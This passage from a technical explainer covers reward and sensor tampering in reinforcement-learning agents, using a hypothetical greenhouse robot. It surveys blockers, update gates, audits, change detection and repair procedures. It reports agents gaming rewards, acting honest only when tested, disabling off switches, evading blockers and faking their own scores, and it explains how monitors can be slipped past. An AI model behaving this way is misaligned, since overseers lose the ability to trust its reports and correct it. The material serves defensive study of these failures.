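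Each game had its own definition of a catastrophe. In Pong it was moving the paddle too close to the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it was shooting one's own barriers. The agents caused no catastrophes in either game. In Road Runner, where the catastrophe was losing a life on the first level, the death rate fell from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame but never reached zero.

An earlier Blocker for Road Runner is relevant to tampering because the agent had a reason to get past it and found a way. Dying at the right moment let the agent replay part of the first level and collect more points. After 16 million frames, the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner of the screen for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker presumably failed to recognise the danger because this position looked different from its training examples. The death rate rose almost to its level without oversight.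 The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the labels and retrained the Blocker, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

The researchers also tried penalising catastrophes without blocking them, but these agents never stopped causing them. In Pong, this was because the agents forgot what they had learned. Once an agent avoids a catastrophe, it no longer receives the penalty, and later updates can erase the lesson. Even after an agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action varied between one in a billion and 0.3. Attempts stopped completely only when the researchers turned off both learning and random choice. A continual learner can't turn off learning, so its Blocker has to stay on for as long as the agent is in service.

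The main obstacle is labour. Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs to spend as

C = t × ρ × N

where t is the time per decision, ρ is the number of observations for each attempted catastrophe, and N is the number of attempts needed to train the Blocker. In Pong, t was 0.8 seconds, ρ was 166 and N was 120, which gives about four and a half hours. If the agent had already learned to avoid most catastrophes, ρ would have been around 100,000, and the same training would have taken 110 days. For Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the dangerous ledges are hard to reach, they estimate at least a year.

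Tampering can be rarer still. If the greenhouse robot reached for the tank once in 40,000 decisions and a person spent one second on each decision, collecting 120 examples would take about 56 days without a break. An engineer could stage examples by moving the arm to the tank by hand, but only for kinds of tampering they had already thought of.

People still do much of this work on real robots. According to *UniIntervene++* (2026), existing systems generally leave the operator to watch the robot, decide when to intervene and provide the correction. The paper's method gives these jobs to a second learning agent and keeps the person as a backup. That reduces the operator's work, but a learned overseer could have blind spots too, as the Blocker did.

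### What a blocked agent learns

Blocking also changes the experience the agent learns from. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the effect depends on the learning rule. Q-learning credits the reward to the action actually carried out, and assumes that the agent will be free to choose the best action at the next step. Overrides therefore don't affect its estimates, and it learns the policy that would be best if nobody intervened.

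Sarsa is similar to Q-learning but uses the value of the next action instead of the highest available value. In Empirical Sarsa, this is the action carried out once any override has been applied. In Virtual Sarsa, it is drawn from the agent's own policy, so the agent ignores overrides as it does in Q-learning. Evolution strategies instead try variations of a whole policy and favour those that collect the most reward.

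Langlois and Everitt compared these methods in a small world where the agent chooses between a real task and a simulated one. Honest work earns a reward of 2 in the real task and 0 in the simulation. Exploiting a flaw in the reward earns 3 in the real task and 1 in the simulation. Before the agent acts in the real task, a supervisor tests its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent loses 3. In 10% of cases, the agent gets the task it did not choose. The average rewards below follow from these rules.

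| Learning rule | Task it chooses | In the simulation | In the real task | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | Real | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulated | Exploits | Tries to exploit, supervisor aborts | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Real | Works honestly | Exploits | 2.7 |
| Honest policy, for comparison | Real | Works honestly | Works honestly | 1.8 |

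For each method, all 100 training runs ended with the same choices. Empirical Sarsa moved to where it was unsupervised, and the evolution strategy learned to look honest during the test. Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa arguably preferable, despite their low reward, because they make the flaw obvious to the supervisor.

Suppose the greenhouse robot uses Q-learning and comes to prefer tampering after one accident on a Sunday, when nobody is there. On Monday it keeps trying to go to the tank, and a person blocks it each time. Blocking, like the bracket in the earlier example, leaves the preference in place, but the long list of blocked attempts in the log is a clear warning. A robot that adapts to overrides might produce no such list, because it could learn to tamper only in the evening.

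Ignoring overrides also has a disadvantage. In a second world, the agent could drink whisky that made its later movements unreliable. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa drank it, while the methods that adapted to overrides avoided it. In a third world, the methods that avoided the whisky disabled their own off switch, and the others left it alone. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa cover only agents that store a separate value for each action and keep experiencing every action. A perfect block prevents the agent from experiencing the blocked action. A robot controlled by a neural network may also respond differently.

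An agent that is penalised for blocked actions, as in Saunders and colleagues' scheme, can learn from the penalty even if it would otherwise ignore the block. It can avoid the penalty by giving up tampering, or by finding a form of tampering that the blocker doesn't recognise.

### Pessimism and a mentor

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an idealized agent that avoids new kinds of accident without being given a list of them. The agent assigns probabilities to many possible models of the world and keeps the most probable ones until their combined probability reaches a threshold β, such as 95%. It then chooses the policy with the best worst-case result across these models. It can also let a mentor, such as a person or a policy known to be safe, choose the next action. The agent is more likely to defer when it estimates that the mentor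 could get much more reward than its own pessimistic plan would, and it always defers if every plan has a worst-case value of zero.

Their main safety theorem concerns any event E that has not happened yet. The probability that the agent never causes E for the first time on its own is at least

1 − (1 − β)/w

where w is the probability that the agent initially gives to one particular model. In that model, the world behaves exactly as the real one does until E happens, and then every reward is zero forever. Nothing the agent observes before E can count against this model any more than against the truth. If β is high enough, the model stays among those the agent considers, and causing E has a worst-case value of zero. The agent therefore does something else or asks the mentor. The earlier theorem about exploration used an imagined heaven to show that certain agents must try everything. This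 proof uses an imagined disaster to keep an agent from trying something new.

The theorem assumes that the true environment is among the agent's models and that its observed rewards always exceed some small positive number. It also requires that a program can recognise E from the agent's history within a set limit on computation. The designers must trust the mentor not to tamper, but they don't have to describe E, so the theorem covers tampering that nobody foresaw.

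In the greenhouse, the mentor might be an experienced grower. If nobody has ever put the probe in the tank, a sufficiently pessimistic robot probably won't be the first to do it. But once the grower has rinsed salt off the probe in the tank, the event has a precedent and the theorem no longer applies to it. A narrower event, such as leaving the probe in the tank while the control program reads it, would still be unprecedented.

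The pessimism required can be extreme. If w is one in a million, a 99% guarantee requires the agent to consider models that cover 99.999999% of its belief. Cohen and Hutter suggest that a long initial period under the mentor's control would help, because the agent would then give more probability to both the true model and its disastrous twin. They don't offer a practical algorithm, because the calculations are intractable except for very simple sets of models.

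The agent explores less as a result. Its performance eventually becomes at least as good as the mentor's, and the probability of asking the mentor falls towards zero, but there is no limit on how long either takes. The agent can do better than its mentor by using familiar actions more wisely. For example, if a mentor chooses heads or tails at random and heads gives twice the reward, the agent learns to choose heads more often. But it may never find a much better method if the mentor never tries it. If a hot summer made it necessary to water at night for the first time, a very pessimistic robot might wait for the grower to do it.

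Cohen and Hutter also discuss an agent whose reward depends on a camera. The agent might believe the reward measures what the camera sees, or how satisfied its operators are. An ordinary Bayesian agent would benefit from seizing the camera to find out which is true. A pessimistic agent that considers both possibilities would expect little reward from seizing the camera in the worst case, so it would have no reason to try. They present this argument as informal and say it does not settle the matter.

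### Keeping the sensor out of reach

Physical limits work regardless of what the agent believes. The simplest one for the greenhouse is to fix a probe in every bed, so the robot has nothing to carry to the tank. This removes the form of tampering that earns the most reward, and the engineer doesn't have to predict how the robot would find it.

But the robot can still affect each probe with its hose, and it has to, because a cage that kept water away from the probe would also keep it from measuring whether the bed was wet. Separation can therefore protect the sensor's position and wiring but only part of its surroundings. It also makes adaptation harder, because a robot that relies on fixed probes can't start looking after a new bed until someone installs a probe there, while a robot with a portable probe can start the same day.

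*ENPIRE* (2026), a system in which coding agents run learning experiments on real robots, limits where and how the robot can move. An attempt that crosses these limits counts as a failure and triggers an automatic reset. In the greenhouse, a reset that returned the probe to the soil would keep one accident from producing a week of false rewards. For a task with zip ties, *ENPIRE* uses two camera views to prevent false positives, since a trick that works from one angle may fail from the other. Two moisture probes in the same gripper would give less protection, because both could end up in the tank.

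Designers can also have the robot explore in a simulator, where it can try strange movements without touching a real sensor and the program can compute the reward directly from the simulated soil. But Behdin and colleagues point out that policies trained only in simulation often fail on physical robots, because simulators model friction, delays and sensor noise inaccurately and real parts wear out. If the robot stops exploring once it reaches the greenhouse, it may never learn to correct for these differences. If it keeps exploring, it can reach the real tank again.

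A compromise is to let the robot explore only while someone is watching, for example during an eight-hour working day. It would then take about three times as long to try the same number of new actions, and it would learn little about conditions that occur mainly at night, such as frost. The team would also have to stop the policy from updating outside those hours. Even with random choices turned off, the robot could knock the probe into the tank by accident, and if it were still learning, this could become a habit overnight.

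## Screening updates and watching for tampering over long deployments

Limits on exploration will not prevent all tampering. An update gate, which decides whether an experience may change the policy, can keep the robot from learning from false readings. Monitoring can reveal the tampering before the habit is fully formed. If both come too late, someone has to correct the robot's policy as well as repair the sensor.

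### Forecasting what an experience would teach

*Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, by Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, describes a gate that predicts how an experience would change the policy before admitting it. The method, MCVL, works with agents that estimate values and learn from a replay buffer. The agent also trains a reward model, a network that predicts the reward for each action in each state. When a new experience arrives, MCVL takes these steps:

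1. It compares the observed reward with the reward model's prediction. If they are close, it admits the experience without further checks.
2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of the agent and gives both the same amount of training. One copy trains on the existing buffer. The other also trains on the new experience, which the program adds to every batch.
3. It runs both resulting policies in a model of the world, from the same starting situations, and scores them with the agent's current estimates, which stay frozen.
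4. It admits the experience if the copy that trained on it scores at least as high as the other. If not, it discards the experience and resets the environment.

A run's score is the discounted sum of the predicted rewards over n steps, plus γⁿ times the agent's estimate of the value after that. In the grid worlds, each copy trained for 5,000 updates, and the score was generally an average over 20 runs of 30 steps.

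Suppose the greenhouse robot's reward model predicts 35 for a probe in a bed and 10 for a probe anywhere else. The robot drops the probe in the tank and receives 100. The copy that trains on this experience learns to go to the tank, but the frozen reward model gives it only 10 per reading. The copy that trains without it keeps watering and scores 35 per reading, so the gate discards the experience.

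The outcome depends on that prediction of 10. A reward model that had learned how the probe responds to water might predict 100 at the tank, and the gate would then admit the experience at step 1. The gate therefore works only if the reward model has learned what the designers want without learning how to fool the probe.

Opryshko and colleagues also tried comparing the policy before and after each update. This did not reliably prevent tampering, because one update barely changes what the agent does. By the time its behaviour changes, the value estimates and the reward model have been trained on enough false reward to score the change favourably. The long forecast shows the effect while the current estimates are still sound.

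### What the gate guarantees

Suppose each policy's score is within ε of its true long-run return. In the worst case, one score is ε too high and the other is ε too low, so the difference between them is off by 2ε. The gate therefore rejects every experience that would lower the true return by more than 2ε, and never rejects one that would raise it by more than 2ε.

If the world model is exact and there are enough runs, the error has the limit

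ε ≤ ε_R · (1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ) + γⁿ · ε_Q

where ε_R is the reward model's largest error in any state and ε_Q is the largest error in the value estimates. With the grid-world settings of γ = 0.95 and n = 30, this is about 15.7ε_R + 0.21ε_Q.

In the greenhouse, watering at a steady 35 is worth 700 at this γ, and a probe left in the tank has a true value of 0. The guarantee covers this case if ε is below 350. If the value estimates simply accumulate the reward model's error over time, that error must stay below 17.5 points everywhere, including at the tank, where the model has no data.

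Opryshko and colleagues expect the real gap to be smaller than 2ε, because the same estimates score both copies and many errors cancel. However, the guarantee covers one experience at a time. In a long series, each admitted experience could make the policy worse by slightly less than 2ε, and together they could ruin it.

### Results in seven simulated tasks

The tests covered four grid worlds and three simulated robots, with ten runs of each. The grid worlds were Absent Supervisor, the tomato world, a version of Rocks and Diamonds, and a new one in which a false bonus tempts the agent to push a box the wrong way. The researchers built these flaws into the robots:

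| Simulated robot | What brings the false reward | Training time compared with the ordinary learner |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching arm | Holding its tip in one small region for 15 steps, as if pressing a hidden button | 1.8 times |
| Four-legged walker | Hitting the ground hard at speed, which overloads the modelled motion sensor | 3.0 times |
| Two-legged runner | Dipping its front at speed, which makes the modelled optical-flow sensor overestimate speed | 4.2 times |

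The ordinary learners exploited the flaws. By the end of training, agents using MCVL performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward in all seven tasks. The arm without the gate consistently found its button while doing its intended task, when a randomly placed target was in the right region. MCVL's slowdown depends mainly on how often a surprising reward triggers the forecasts.

A simpler method did almost as well. The researchers froze the reward model after its initial training, removed the gate and trained the agent only on predicted rewards. The resulting agent matched the one trained on true reward in five of the seven tasks. It failed in Absent Supervisor, where nine of ten runs did worse than the worst run with true reward, and in the tomato world, where the comparison was unfair because only the gate had an accurate world model. Forecasting therefore helps most when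 the initial data don't capture the true reward. A permanently frozen reward model is also a poor fit for a continual learner because it could never learn, for example, that a new crop needs wetter soil.

### What the gate needs to know beforehand

MCVL has to start from experiences that contain no tampering, because otherwise its estimates can't distinguish real progress from false reward. Without this data, the box-pushing agent tampered like an ordinary learner. A hundred training steps in a safe version of the world were enough for some runs, and 300 for all of them. For the simulated robots, the researchers used random movements, which were unlikely to trigger the flaws. In the greenhouse, someone could cover the tank and record several days of watering.

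That recording would become outdated as the plants grew and changed the greenhouse. When the researchers made a much smaller change, increasing the number of supervisors on the screen from one to ten, the gate detected exploits less consistently, although only the appearance of the world had changed.

To prevent tampering in the tomato world, the researchers also had to give MCVL a world model that tracked which tomatoes were really wet. The bucket in that world makes every tomato look watered, so a world model that predicts what the agent will see predicts healthy tomatoes, and the reward model scores them highly. A greenhouse gate would likewise need a model of the soil built from data other than the misplaced probe's readings. The main results for the other tasks also relied on the simulator's exact rules. The box-pushing world was the only one where the researchers showed that a learned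 model could replace those rules.

Small steps towards tampering can pass the gate. In the grid worlds, with rewards scaled from −1 to 1, MCVL ignored differences under 0.05. This equals 2.5 points on the probe's scale, so a robot that shades the soil and gets 37 instead of 35 would learn from that reading without a check. The reward model would also be trained on the reading, so it would be slightly corrupted when it evaluates the next step.

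MCVL discards a suspect experience instead of adding a penalty. Penalties worked less well because they accumulated in the buffer and discouraged both copies from tampering during the forecast, which made new cases harder to recognise. The reset in step 4 is also necessary, since the gate sometimes missed a second exploit in the same episode. A greenhouse can't reset itself, but the robot could stop learning until someone puts the probe back.

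The gate doesn't stop the robot from exploring, so a random movement can still put the probe in the tank, and the seedlings will dry out unless someone notices.

### How many audits fit before the next update

Tampering can become entrenched before anyone detects it. If the robot makes one decision a second and learns from each, an hourly audit allows up to 3,600 tampered steps before anyone checks, and 1,800 on average. In the earlier Q-learning example, one tampered reward was enough to change the preferred action.

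The team can delay learning instead of inspecting every second. If every experience waits a day before it enters the replay buffer, 24 hourly audits take place first. Even if each audit finds a misplaced probe only half the time, the chance that all 24 miss it is 1 in 17 million, provided their errors are independent. They aren't independent if a bench hides the probe from the only camera, because every audit will then miss it.

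When an audit finds a problem, the team deletes everything recorded since the last clean audit. Because of the delay, the robot reacts to a heatwave a day late.

These figures hold for lasting tampering, such as leaving the probe in the tank. A robot might instead dip the probe just before each reading and return it to the soil afterwards. If the probe is out of place for a fraction f of the time, the chance that m audits at random moments all miss it is

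(1 − f)ᵐ

With f at 1%, a day's 24 audits miss the tampering 79% of the time. It takes 299 audits, or more than 12 days, to reach a 95% chance of catching it.

The team can do better by checking the probe's position at the moment of the reading. If the robot tampers with every reading and an inspector checks a random tenth of them, the inspector will first catch it after ten readings on average, or 100 minutes. The choice should be random because an agent can learn to behave well during predictable tests, as the evolution strategy did in Langlois and Everitt's experiment. Storing a photograph with each reading would let an inspector find momentary tampering afterward, while the data are still waiting to be used.

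### Comparison with another sensor

A second sensor can check every reading. If x is the probe's reading and y is the reading of a reference sensor that the robot can't reach, the program can calculate

z = (x − y − b) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)

Here b is the usual difference between the sensors, and σₓ and σᵧ are the standard deviations of their random errors. The formula assumes these errors are independent. With σₓ = 3 and σᵧ = 4, the denominator is 5. If the probe in the tank reads 100 while the reference reads 35, z = 13, which random error could hardly explain. If a hose drips beside the probe and raises its reading to 45 while the reference reads 35, z = 2. Random error alone would produce a z at least that high about once in 44 readings.

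Averaging helps with such moderate errors. Over 16 readings the random error falls to a quarter, so the same drip gives z = 8. But averaging can't help if water from the hose reaches both sensors, because the difference between their readings then disappears. A reference sensor needs to be independent of the robot's actions as well as of the probe's electronics.

### Small shifts and cumulative sums

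Cumulative-sum change detection, or CUSUM, adds up small departures from normal until they are too large to ignore. For upward shifts, the program updates a running total C after each reading:

C ← max(0, C + x − μ − k)

where μ is the normal reading and k is an allowance for ordinary variation. It raises an alarm when C passes a threshold h.

Suppose normal readings average 35 with a standard deviation of 3, and the team accepts about one false alarm a year. If the readings are independent and normally distributed, k = 1 and h = 39 meet this target, and so does an alarm for any single reading above about 47.

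| Tampering | Average reading | Average delay, single-reading alarm | Average delay, CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shading the soil | 37 | About 25 days | About 6 hours |
| Dripping hose | 45 | Under an hour | Under an hour |
| Probe in the tank | 100 | First reading | First reading |

Either method easily detects an unusually large jump. Each reading from the shaded soil would look normal on its own, so only the persistence of these readings reveals the shading. Real soil dries slowly, so successive readings aren't independent and the team would need a higher threshold.

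If the program recalculates μ, the normal reading, every week, a robot whose tampering adds two points a month may never trigger the alarm, because each week's false readings become the standard for the next. If μ never changes, a better watering policy also triggers the alarm. Applying CUSUM to the difference between the probe and the reference avoids much of this trade-off, because real changes in the soil affect both readings.

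The monitor also has to count missing readings, in case the robot has learned to pull out its cable over dry beds.

### Most alarms will be innocent

Sensors can fail without being tampered with. A company with 1,000 probes that each fail once a year gets about 2.7 false alarms a day (1,000/365). If real tampering happens ten times a year across the fleet and the monitor catches every case, only 10 of the 1,010 alarms a year, or about 1%, are tampering. Staff who find an ordinary fault, such as a broken cable, 99 times out of 100 will probably stop checking carefully.

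A second check improves these odds. Suppose someone looks at a photograph after each alarm, recognises 90% of tampering and mistakes 1% of faults for tampering. That leaves 9 real cases and 10 false ones a year, few enough to investigate properly.

An alarm caused by a hardware fault rather than tampering is still useful to an update gate, because the robot shouldn't learn from a broken probe either. The team can hold back the data after every alarm and find the cause later. They need to know the cause before making repairs, since replacing hardware won't be enough to fix a robot that has learned to tamper.

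Some continual learners instead respond to surprises by starting to learn. *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback* (2026) describes a system that does this when its monitoring signals indicate a change. After the researchers weakened one joint of a simulated walker, its reward dropped, the system quickly detected the problem, and the walker learned to walk again with slightly less reward than before. New learning is the right response to a worn joint. But if a sudden rise in reward from sensor tampering also triggered learning, the system could reinforce the tampering.

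Benchmarks can test whether a detector catches such faults. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026) simulates sensor dropouts, mixed-up signals and stuck actuators. But these are equipment failures, so a detector that finds them all may still miss tampering by an agent that gains from a false but plausible reading.

### How well detectors have done

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt found in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022) that a more capable agent could suddenly start to exploit a faulty reward. They proposed detecting such agents by comparing their choices with those of a trusted policy, but no single detector worked best in all of the simulated tasks.

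The comparison is harder for a continual learner because its designers want it to depart from the old policy. Opryshko and colleagues examined a related safeguard, a penalty for straying from a trusted policy. In Rocks and Diamonds, they found that no penalty strength in any of ten runs ranked the best honest policy above both the tampering policy and the original policy.

*Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) combined six detectors and tested them on 2,156 simulated episodes that experts had labelled. Of the episodes the system flagged, 78.4% were real cases of reward hacking, and it found 81.7% of all such cases. Both figures were lower for reward tampering, at 72.1% and 74.8%. The tampering detector looks for unusual statistics in the rewards, such as spikes and sudden changes.

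In this test set, 21.3% of episodes contained hacking. The overall figures imply that the system flagged about 6% of episodes without hacking. If only one episode in 1,000 contained hacking and the error rates stayed the same, about 1.3% of its alarms would be correct. Two of the detectors also compare the observed reward with the true reward, which isn't available in a real greenhouse.

In the paper's three studies, the average delay in detecting hacking ranged from 8.7 to 15.2 episodes. In about two thirds of cases, hacking emerged gradually, over 200 episodes or more, so an alarm after a dozen episodes could come early in the process. In about a quarter, the whole change took 10 to 20 episodes. Shihab and colleagues expect worse results in real deployments, where conditions change and agents may learn to evade the detectors.

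Language models can also search training logs for the start of an exploit. Wang and colleagues planted bonuses for warm closings and self-praise, then built an agent that located the start of the exploits better than general coding agents did. They tested the agent mainly on one small model, and it doesn't propose repairs.

### Agents that rewrite their own programs

Some agents improve by editing the program that runs them, without changing the weights of the underlying language model. This program typically includes the code that scores each version and chooses which one to keep. In *Auditing Harness Tampering in Self-Improving Agents*, Wang, Zhang and Shao (2026) give the example of a two-line edit that replaces the recorded accuracy with 1.0. Besides falsified measurements, they also count other problems as tampering, such as missing records and unauthorised access.

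They used a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to audit published runs of four such systems and of a fifth, ScientistOne, whose agents edit only their workspace.

| System | Iterations with at least one finding | Average number of findings that the final best agent carried |
|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | Unknown |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.3 |
| DGM | 63.1% | 3.5 |
| HyperAgents | 73.6% | 5.2 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 1.0 |

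In DGM and HyperAgents, some edits from the first ten iterations remained at the end of runs of 80 to 100 iterations. This is the closest evidence of tampering that persists across many rounds of selection in a self-modifying system. Unlike a learned habit, though, an edit stays in the code without further reward, and the agent's descendants inherit it until something removes it, even if it no longer helps them.

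The percentages are uncertain because the auditor makes mistakes. In a test with planted edits, it found 74.9% of the tampering and wrongly flagged 6.3% of harmless edits. At that rate, it would wrongly flag 48% of changes made up of ten harmless edits. The true rate is probably lower, since the researchers designed the harmless test edits to resemble tampering. Wang, Zhang and Shao also inspected a sample of the auditor's real findings by hand.

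### Repairing the robot

After tampering, the team has to repair the greenhouse, the stored data and the policy together, because any one of them can corrupt the others again. A full repair could go as follows:

1. Stop both learning and exploration, and save the logs.
2. Return the probe to the soil, and check it against the reference sensor in dry and wet beds.
3. Find out when the tampering began, using photographs, the reference readings and the last clean audit.
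4. Restore the network weights from before that time, together with the reward model and any running averages.
5. Delete all later experiences from the replay buffer unless another source confirms them. If several robots share data, do this for all of them.
6. Block the route to the tank, so that the restored robot doesn't find it again.
7. Test the policy under supervision, then resume learning with more frequent audits.

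Restoring old weights avoids the slow unlearning calculated earlier, but it removes whatever the robot has legitimately learned since then. The team can recover some of this by retraining the restored network on the confirmed experiences. The team also needs a copy from before the tampering began. If the tampering is discovered only when seedlings wilt three days later, a team that keeps only the last two nightly copies has no clean copy to restore.

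When tampering develops gradually, the logs may not show clearly when it began. The team can then run stored copies of the policy in a mock-up of the aisle and see which ones reach for the tank. If the preference appeared once and stayed, the team can test the middle copy to learn which half contains the change, then repeat the process on that half. With 64 nightly copies, this takes six tests.

Restoring part of a network can be enough when the fault is confined to that part. During the training of Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a large language model, the component that distributes work among the model's subnetworks drifted until some of them received almost none. When the researchers restored only this component's original weights, the distribution recovered almost fully and benchmark performance stayed the same. This drift wasn't tampering, and a tampering habit may be spread across the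 network, so restoring all the weights is safer.

If an agent edits its own program, the team also has to restore the code, including the code that scores and records results. Otherwise, a clean model would inherit the old false score.

### Training against the monitor

After a repair, a team may want to use its detector to punish tampering. According to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), how well a detection signal works depends on whether developers train the model against it, use it as a fixed filter, or reserve it for later investigations.

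Xiaomi combined two of these uses. The team regularly audited records of the model's attempts and closed the loopholes it found. In some coding tasks, a grading model also set the reward for confirmed cheating to zero, so the monitor's judgments trained the model. The share of attempts with confirmed cheating stayed below 2% throughout training. That is a good result if the grader catches most cheating, but the figure excludes any cheating the grader missed. At about 25,000 attempts per update, 2% would be about 500 confirmed cases.

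Training can reward whatever tampering the monitor misses, as in REALab, where an agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time. Suppose the greenhouse camera recognises the probe in the tank 99% of the time but in a damp sponge only 10% of the time. Penalising the robot after each detection makes the tank unattractive but leaves the sponge rewarding. Discarding the detected experiences is gentler because it doesn't push the robot away from the tank, but nine in ten sponge experiences still enter the buffer and strengthen the habit of using the sponge.

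The team should therefore keep at least one check out of both the reward and the gate. Someone could inspect a few random beds each week and use the results only to decide whether to stop the robot. If the team keeps restarting the robot until it passes, this still selects somewhat for robots that pass the inspection, but a few decisions a year give the learning process far less to exploit than a penalty at every reading.
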